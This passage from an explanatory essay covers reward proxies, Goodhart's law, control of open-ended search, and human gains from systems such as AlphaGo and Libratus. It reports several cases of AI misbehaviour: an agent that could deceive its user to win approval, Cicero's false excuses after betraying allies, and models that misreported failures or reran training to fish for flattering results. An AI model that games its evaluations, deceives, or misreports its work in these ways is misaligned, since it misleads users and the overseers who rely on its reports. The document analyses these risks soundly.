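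| Variety lost | Less of the room covered as preferences count for more | Little exploration under strict scores or two requests | Skills outside the named kinds |

### Rewards measured in the world

A judge that scores behaviour by how it looks may be wrong about its effects. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose basing rewards on measurements such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. They expect agents to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. Under their proposal, a user states an aim, and a neural network turns it into a reward by combining the relevant signals. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user's feedback then adjusts the network.

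Each signal on its own is a proxy that is easy to exploit. For example, a robot could raise the step count by strapping the counter to the dog. The proposal relies on the user to notice and complain, and the network would then give steps less weight.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, objected in a 2025 post that the essay leaves the technical alignment problem unsolved. An agent can influence the user's feedback as well as the step counter, so a sufficiently capable one could earn approval by deceiving or manipulating the user. Nothing in the proposal would make it care about the user's welfare for its own sake.

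In their essay, Silver and Sutton offer a partial reply. They suggest that people could change a reward at the first signs of concern, for example before an agent told to make paperclips had used up the Earth's resources. They add that learning from physical experience takes time, which would slow a runaway process. This is a reasonable answer for a clumsy agent whose tricks people can see, but it does not address the agent Byrnes has in mind, which could foresee the correction and keep anyone from becoming concerned.

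### Optimising the judge

These methods all replace a crude proxy with a better one. Goodhart's law still applies, because a language model's judgment of what is interesting and a network trained on 1,400 comparisons are still proxies.

The clearest case comes from a method that Yang and colleagues compared with FoG. It trains a classifier on a few videos of good and bad behaviour and rewards the agent for behaviour the classifier accepts. The classifier was more than 97% accurate on the videos, but it relied partly on the colour of the ground, which was a reliable sign of good behaviour only in the examples people had chosen. When the cheetah flipped over in ways the videos didn't include, the classifier still gave it high scores, and the cheetah flipped in more than 35% of episodes.

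Another result looks like a case of over-optimisation but may not be one. When Yang and colleagues trained an agent on CLIP's scores alone, it learned only to hold static poses. They blame noise in the scores. The formula may also be at fault, because it turns the two similarities $c_1$ and $c_2$ into

$$\frac{e^{c_1}}{e^{c_1} + e^{c_2}}$$

If the similarities differ by 0.03, a good picture scores 0.507 and a bad one 0.493. The agent would then have had almost nothing to optimise, so standing still would be a natural result.

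Small error rates can also add up when an agent tries repeatedly. In a check of 100 attempts, the GPT-3.5 judge in the text kitchen wrongly accepted 9% of failures. If its mistakes were independent, 20 failed attempts at a goal would produce at least one false success with probability

$$1 - 0.91^{20} \approx 85\%$$

That agent kept the shortest sequence of actions that the judge had accepted for each goal. If the judge wrongly accepted a sequence that skipped a necessary step, that sequence could replace a longer one that worked. Colas and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, but the rule favours such errors.

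Adding a second judge to watch the first only moves the problem to the second judge, which is also a proxy. To avoid adding judges indefinitely, the system needs either something that the agent's optimisation doesn't control or a limit on the optimisation itself.

Fresh human input helps because people can respond to what the agent is doing now. Both HaSD and SRSD collect feedback during training, so people may see a new trick that the agent discovers. But SRSD's longer runs lasted two million steps, or 80,000 stretches of the length that people label, so 1,400 labels cover less than 2% of them. The choice of stretches therefore matters. With random sampling, only 2% of the labels for one simulated body went to relevant behaviour. SRSD raised that share to more than half by showing people more of the behaviour it predicts is relevant. If the network wrongly classifies a trick as running,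 people are therefore more likely to see the trick than they would be with random sampling. If it wrongly classifies valuable behaviour as irrelevant, people can't correct the error, because SRSD stops showing them that behaviour.

An outside check is one that the agent can't pass just by looking right. The code that tested the cheetah's tilt gave the same result whatever the colour of the ground. A household robot could weigh the glass of water before and after carrying it. These checks are easy to run and hard to game, but they cover only what someone thought to measure. A robot that carried the glass on its back would still pass.

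Developers can also limit the reward an agent can get from the judge. FoG's score has only two values, so once a picture counts as upright, the cheetah gets no extra reward for looking more upright. This removes the incentive to search for extreme cases, where a judge's errors tend to be largest, but the agent can still exploit any state that the judge wrongly accepts. Theory also supports restraint, since a weak proxy that is useful when optimized lightly can be harmful when optimized heavily.

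### What control costs

Every form of guidance rules something out, possibly the discovery that people would have valued most. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) illustrates this with two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, while in the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell each other. The second society seems likely to make much slower progress, but the first may also discover and publish new ways to do harm. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to know the best balance between freedom and control.

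They argue that open-ended search is harder to control than ordinary training because people influence it so indirectly. The designer of a search is like an economic regulator, who can set incentives but can't specify the products. Their main example is biological evolution, which selected only for survival and reproduction but produced intelligent humans who now use contraception and pursue art and justice. They think nearly everything of moral worth came from people moving beyond what evolution selected for. Holding agents tightly to the incentives of a search might keep them from doing something similar.

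This argument also supports the opposite worry, because a designer who wanted only reproduction would see contraception as a serious failure. The example shows that agents can pursue goals other than the one they were selected for, but people approve of the result partly because they are those agents.

Ecoffet and colleagues consider the evidence from nature inconclusive. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs and produced tame foxes within 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape the products of an open-ended process by selecting among them. But the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage without solving the problem. Breeders worked on one species at a time and judged each generation, whereas nobody could take the toads back.

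In the later experiments, guidance sometimes limited exploration and sometimes helped agents learn more. HaSD covered less of the room as human preferences counted for more, and strict scoring kept FoG's four-legged robot near its starting point. But the agent with a language model as judge learned more tasks in total than the one without, and GANGSTR did best with a moderate amount of tutoring. One explanation is that exploration time is limited, so guidance helps when it steers an agent away from places with little to learn and hurts when it blocks a route to something better. Designers often can't tell in advance which effect a restriction will have.

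These experiments also measure something narrower than Ecoffet and colleagues had in mind. They count squares of floor visited or tasks learned from a list, so neither count would include a discovery that nobody expected. SRSD is the most relevant here, because it can learn only skills that people recognise as meaningful. Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation but consider it desirable when the aim is aligned behaviour. They are probably right about a robot in a family home, but in a program looking for new mathematics or materials, the restriction could exclude the most valuable results.

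Selecting among finished results interferes least with the search, but it demands a lot of human attention. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying which kinds of human input have the most effect, and whether learned models of human preferences could take over some of the work, although using such models would bring back the problem of optimising the judge. Selection also comes too late if the search itself does damage, so they ask whether a system can find good results without ever trying the catastrophic ones. Hughes and colleagues hope to borrow methods for this from reinforcement learning, such as safe exploration and penalties for large effects on the surroundings. Such a penalty might stop a robot from smashing belongings while leaving it free to experiment with the cutlery. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, add that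 people would have to keep updating these constraints because the agent and its surroundings both change.

Another way to reduce the downsides of control is to let the agent explore freely in simulation, where a robot can drop wine glasses without doing harm, and restrict it only in the real world. But Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from moving agents out of simulation, since a simulation always leaves something out. People who approved a way of carrying glasses in simulation would need to approve it again in a real kitchen, where the floor may be wet.

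## What people have been able to use from self-directed systems

When a system explores and people keep only the results they want, their gain depends on what the system finds and whether they can tell good results from bad ones. Games provide the clearest examples, because the rules determine who wins and experts can study every move afterwards.

### A stone on the fifth line

In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its Move 37 was a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one) on the fifth line from the edge. In the accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected, David Silver of DeepMind recalls that players learn from childhood to make this move only on the third or fourth line, and that some thought the operator had made a mistake. His colleague Marc Lanctot,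 watching in London, spent the next hour or two with others there trying to work out what the program was planning.

AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, estimated the chance that a person would play move 37 at about one in ten thousand. But surprising moves were easy to find. About 325 points on the board were still empty, and a professional would almost never have played on most of them because they were bad moves. Move 37 stood out because AlphaGo also estimated that it would help to win. A program rewarded only for surprising go players could have chosen almost any bad move instead.

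Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself. Silver says that over 40 days of training it rediscovered the joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years. It then replaced some of them with sequences nobody knew, which professionals now study and play. The rediscovery probably helped people trust the new sequences, since a program that had found the known good ones by itself was more likely to be right about the unfamiliar ones.

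The effect on players shows up in their games. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. It used a superhuman go program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the alternatives, which took 58 billion simulated game patterns. If the program estimates a player's chance at 52% after the move played and 55% after the best alternative, the move was three percentage points worse than the best alternative.

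Scientific American reports that, by this measure, the quality of human decisions stayed much the same for 66 years, then began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also made more novel moves, meaning moves not found in earlier recorded games. Before AlphaGo, novel moves had on average contributed less to good decisions than familiar ones. Shin and colleagues found that after AlphaGo, novelty was associated with higher-quality decisions.

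Shin and his co-authors write only that AI "may have improved" human decisions, since a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, though the 66 flat years beforehand make a coincidence less likely. Their measure can also overrate copied moves, because it scores each move by a superhuman program's estimate of how the game will go from there, and a person who copies the move may not know how to follow it up. A move copied from a program also counts as novel the first time a professional plays it. A rise in novelty therefore doesn't by itself show that players were thinking more freely, though they were using the programs' discoveries either way.

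### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players had to work out AlphaGo's ideas from its moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas directly from the network of AlphaZero, which mastered chess through self-play without human supervision. They looked for directions in its internal representation that separate the lines of play it prefers from worse ones it considered. They kept a direction only if another network could learn the corresponding concept from example positions and the concept contained something that human games did not.

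Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and did better on new positions of the same kind. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that people don't have, and that people can learn it.

The study had only four players, and practice on one type of puzzle can help even if a player hasn't learned the intended idea. Solving selected positions is also easier than recognising during a tournament game that an idea applies. The first filter discarded any concept that another network couldn't learn from examples, leaving those most likely to be teachable. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not what share of them. That may be enough for practical purposes, since a family can benefit from copying one trick its robot has discovered for wet glasses without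 understanding the rest.

### Strategies that people adopt in part

Poker players learned from Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017, that betting more than the pot can be a good strategy. People usually bet between a quarter of the pot and all of it, but Libratus sometimes bet around \$10,000 into a pot of \$100 or \$200. Noam Brown, who led the project, told an interviewer that strong players had ignored such overbets because they associated them with bad players, who go all in for no reason. The professionals lost even though the researchers gave them a log each evening of every hand the program had held. Overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

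Some useful strategies are uncomfortable for people to play. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays a version of *Diplomacy*, a board game about European powers, in which players can't talk to one another. When it played Germany, normally a land power, it built fleets and left its western border weak, and France usually didn't attack. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that he copied its tactic of seizing easily defended areas when under attack, which helped him match its results for much of one tournament. He suspects its full German opening would raise his average, but he won't play it because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he might have done well in.

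Zijlstra's reluctance is about the objective. Suppose a cautious opening reliably earns 5 points, and a bold one earns 12 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The bold opening averages 6 points, so a program trained to maximise its average will choose it, while a person who values consistency may prefer the cautious one. Zijlstra understood the strategy and could see that it worked, but it was only partly useful to him.

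Another program from Meta, Cicero, plays the full game, negotiating in ordinary English. Its developers trained it not to send messages that misstated its plans. A filter also removed messages that would harm its position, so when it planned to betray an ally it often stopped replying. In the next round it would apologise for not having seen the message in time. Zijlstra found that this worked surprisingly well, provided Cicero didn't try it twice on the same player. People had set the goal of winning, and the game's result measured it accurately, but few would want an assistant that learned to avoid replying and then give a false excuse.

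### Optical tables and fusion reactors

When a program proposes something in physics that experts believe is impossible, they can test it in a laboratory. Mario Krenn and colleagues in Vienna wrote a program called Melvin to design quantum optics experiments. A physicist specifies the quantum state the experiment should produce. Melvin combines virtual components such as crystals, mirrors and beam splitters, calculates the resulting state, and keeps an arrangement that meets the specification. It then simplifies the arrangement and stores it as a building block for later designs, so it develops some of its own intermediate steps. Dharna and colleagues cite this line of work as a case where researchers first dismissed proposed experiments as impossible and later validated them.

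The calculation mattered here because it didn't depend on what anyone found plausible. A physicist who kept only the designs that seemed sensible would have thrown away the discovery.

The controller that DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center built for a fusion reactor in 2022 had less freedom, because engineers specified the shape, position and current of the plasma, a superheated gas. The controller set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils to meet those targets. It learned by trial and error in a simulator before running on the real machine. It held several shapes, including one with two separate plasmas in the same vessel.

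An unrestricted controller might have scored highly in conditions that the simulator modelled badly, much as the *Doom* agent exploited imaginary monsters. The engineers knew where their simulator was unreliable, so they were able to write penalties and stopping rules that kept the controller away from those conditions and from the limits of the equipment. The controller chose only how to reach targets that people had set, so its success is good evidence for reinforcement learning but little evidence about machines that choose their own goals.

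### Who set the aim, and what checked the result

The table sets these cases beside some of the systems that went further in choosing their own goals, problems or learning signals.

| System | Who set the final aim | Who set the intermediate goals | What checked the result | What people gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero | People: win at go | The program, through self-play | The rules of go | New moves and corner sequences |
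| AlphaZero's concepts | People: win at chess, then teach it | The program; people chose what to teach | The rules of chess, then new test positions | Ideas that four grandmasters could apply |
| Libratus | People: win at poker | The program | The outcome of each hand | A better use of very large bets |
| Melvin | Physicists: a specified quantum state | The program, by storing useful arrangements | Calculation, then experiments | Experiments nobody had thought of |
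| Plasma controller | Engineers: shape, position and current | Engineers, through the reward | A simulator, then the reactor | Control of difficult plasma shapes |
| Self-play on Python and Lean | People: ability at code and proof | A proposer | Python or Lean | Stronger solvers |
| Discovered learning rules | People: reward in games | A search chose what agents should predict | Game scores | A better way to train agents |
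| Agents on the simulated island | Nobody | The agents | Four goals that researchers set later | Notes that helped with those goals |

In every row but the last, people set the final aim and something outside the system checked the result. These cases can't establish that both conditions are necessary, because hardly anyone has tried doing without them on a large scale. People also tend to write about surprising successes and failures, so we can't estimate from these cases how often a self-directed system produces nothing of interest.

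Two experiments are counterexamples. The island agents were given only a description of their character, yet they learned techniques that helped with later tasks. Models trained by majority vote got better at mathematics for a while with no outside check on their answers. But people later supplied the aim missing from the first experiment and the check missing from the second. Researchers chose the tasks on which the island notes proved valuable, and they could tell when voting had stopped helping only by using problems with known answers. People can therefore supply an aim late or check results only occasionally, but nobody could have identified the gains in these experiments without that aim and that check.

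A human aim and an outside check don't guarantee a useful result. Cicero had both, and so did the theorem-proving run without a Guide, in which Lean verified every proof while the proposer filled the training set with long either-or statements. Dharna and colleagues include human scientific judgement among their conditions for useful discovery, along with well-scoped objectives and rigorous verification. Someone with that judgement might have noticed the either-or theorems long before the number of proved targets fell behind.

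### Reaching an ambitious goal without aiming at it

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that fixed aims work for modest projects but get in the way of ambitious ones. The steps that lead to a distant goal often don't resemble it. Vacuum tubes were essential to early electronic computers, but someone in the nineteenth century who wanted a computer would have had no reason to work on them. A search that rewards resemblance to the goal will score such steps poorly and abandon them. Stanley and Lehman therefore recommend collecting whatever is new and interesting, because each find may lead to others that nobody could have foreseen.

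They reached this view partly through Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked a picture, the site produced variations on it, and the visitor chose which of these to vary again. Stanley once bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face, whose eyes moved down and became wheels. He hadn't been trying to make a car, and someone who was would not have started with that picture.

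A well-known experiment used a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. A search that favoured controllers that finished near the exit kept sending the robot into the dead ends and solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs. A search that ignored the distance to the exit and favoured controllers that finished somewhere new solved it in 39.

This is strong evidence that a misleading measure of progress can be worse than none, but weaker evidence that goals a machine sets for itself are useful. The researchers still wanted the robot to reach the exit, and they checked for that throughout. They also defined "new" by where the robot finished, which is what matters in a maze, and the walls left few places to go. When they removed part of the outer wall, the search for novelty succeeded in only a handful of runs out of a hundred, because the robot could keep finding new places outside.

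On Picbreeder, people selected the images at every step. The alien's face survived because someone liked it. The site had no final aim, so it is a counterexample to the idea that people must fix one in advance, but it depended on human judgement even more than AlphaGo did. History gives the argument less support than it seems to, partly because we have mostly forgotten the stepping stones that led nowhere. The people who developed vacuum tubes also had definite purposes, such as detecting and amplifying radio signals, and the tubes lasted because they served them. That suggests pursuing many modest aims and watching for unexpected uses, rather than having no aims.

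More recent experiments disagree on how well a search can work without a target. Invented theorems worked as stepping stones only when the proposer had access to the target, but networks trained only on programs they had invented became better at predicting real text and music. Most likely, self-set goals are useful as intermediate steps, especially when nobody knows what progress looks like, and most of their value to people comes from selection. Lehman himself later worked on OMNI, which uses a language model to reject boring tasks.

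### The cost of sifting

Selecting afterwards takes work, and the amount depends on how rare the useful results are. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of a system's results are useful and that an expert needs $c$ hours to judge each one. A filter passes a fraction $s$ of the useful results and a fraction $f$ of the useless ones, and the expert reads whatever passes. The expert's time per useful result found is

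$$c \times \frac{p s + (1-p) f}{p s}$$

If one result in a thousand is useful and an expert needs an hour to judge each one, the expert spends 1,000 hours per useful result without a filter. A filter that passes 90% of the useful results and 1% of the useless ones cuts this to about 12 hours. If the filter instead passes 10% of the useless ones, the expert spends about 112 hours.

In Go, filtering takes very little effort because the program can play out its ideas and count the wins, so it can try millions of bad ones. A proof checker helps much less when a system invents its own theorems. If every theorem the system submits is valid, the checker rejects none of them ($s = f = 1$), and the expert again needs 1,000 hours.

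People also reject useful results when they filter what a system finds. Poker players rejected overbets because bad players used them, and physicists first dismissed some of the machine-designed experiments. The more people filter by what looks sensible, the more likely they are to discard the finds that justified letting the system search freely.

Current AI models cannot yet do this sifting reliably themselves. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is the more serious weakness in a system that filters its own discoveries, because it lets through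 the same errors the system tends to produce.

In an earlier round of the same tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the models under test too little room to write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026). Their report, *We tried to automate Epoch*, also found that Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that called for judgement.

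Sifting out useful results is even harder when a model makes its results look better than they are. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method that matched the improvement from a recent human paper neither had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Both reran almost identical training runs and reported flattering results, and Fable 5's notes describe the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

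Picking the best of several runs is another case of regressional Goodhart. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the method's average by about 1.5 points, even if the method is worthless. The write-ups mentioned the reruns only in passing or left them out, so the researchers had to check every result themselves. People had set the aim and chosen the score in this test, but that again was not enough to prevent the problem.

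### Solving and understanding

Mathematicians have argued about this more openly than anyone, because machines can now solve their hardest problems. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they object that AI companies treat this as a benchmark when solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding.

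The declaration in effect applies Goodhart's law. For generations, solving a famous problem required new ideas, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the solution until a student could learn it from a textbook. A solution was therefore a reliable sign that understanding had grown. A machine that goes straight to the solution can break that link, and the medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground". Peter Scholze, one of the signatories, had already said in June, in support of the earlier Leiden Declaration, that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding (Universiteit Leiden, 2026).

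The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers agreed with much of this but declined to sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum of mathematicians. Some want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, others the reverse, and he doesn't want to call either temperament wrong. In terms of proxies, he doubts that mathematicians share one true objective.

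Gowers also gives an example of what people may lose. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but while looking at the gaps between successive cubes he noticed that repeatedly taking differences between successive $n$th powers eventually gives a constant, $n!$. For the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, the differences are 3, 5, 7, and the differences between those are 2, 2. When he later met the subject in class, he understood it much better for having found it himself. The economist Joshua Gans makes a similar comparison in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), recalling how people who went to a library for one book would find a better one beside it. Someone who receives the answer directly doesn't get the chance to make such discoveries.

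Two further replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, notes that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages, too many for one person to fully absorb. He sees verified machine proofs as more tools of this kind. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but objects that universities have long rewarded publications instead. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) likewise argues that what machines now produce was always the residue of mathematical work, and that the economics of the field led people to confuse this residue with the work itself long before AI.

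Go offers an encouraging example of people coming to understand what a machine has discovered. Players learned from the new corner sequences even though the machine had found them. But they had a strong reason to study the machine because it helped them win, and they could try out an idea the same afternoon. A young mathematician gets little credit for spending three years explaining a theorem that a machine has already proved. If Doğan is right about incentives, whether people come to understand these results will depend as much on universities and journals as on AI companies.

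### Results that nobody can follow

People can use a result long before they understand it, as with OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) notes that by mid-November 2026, physicists appointed by the company had affirmed the version written in Lean, but the 1,147-page written proof had not been released. A mathematician could already build on the theorem without having read the argument.

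That kind of use still requires some understanding. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement means what people think it does. If a definition were slightly wrong, a perfect proof could establish the wrong theorem. So people can skip the proof only if they understand the statement, which is usually far shorter. Similarly, people can see that the plasma is in the right place without interpreting the controller's network, as long as the instruments measure what matters.

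Understanding becomes more important when people want to extend a result or use it in new conditions. The rest of the Yang–Mills problem was still open in late November, and anyone tackling it needs the ideas in the proof as well as the conclusion. Understanding also affects what people can learn. A small game-playing system called M-FOS discovered on its own how to extort points from an opponent over repeated rounds. Researchers could recognise the strategy because human theorists had described it within the previous fifteen years. Dharna and colleagues observe that with slightly different timing, the machine would have been first. People would then have had to work out why the program won.

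The household robot's unexplained grip on wet glasses is useful in the same limited way. The family can count the glasses the robot drops and keep using it as long as the count stays at zero. If they buy heavier glasses and the robot starts dropping them, nobody will know which part of the grip to change, and the robot will have to relearn by trial and error, breaking some glasses in the process.
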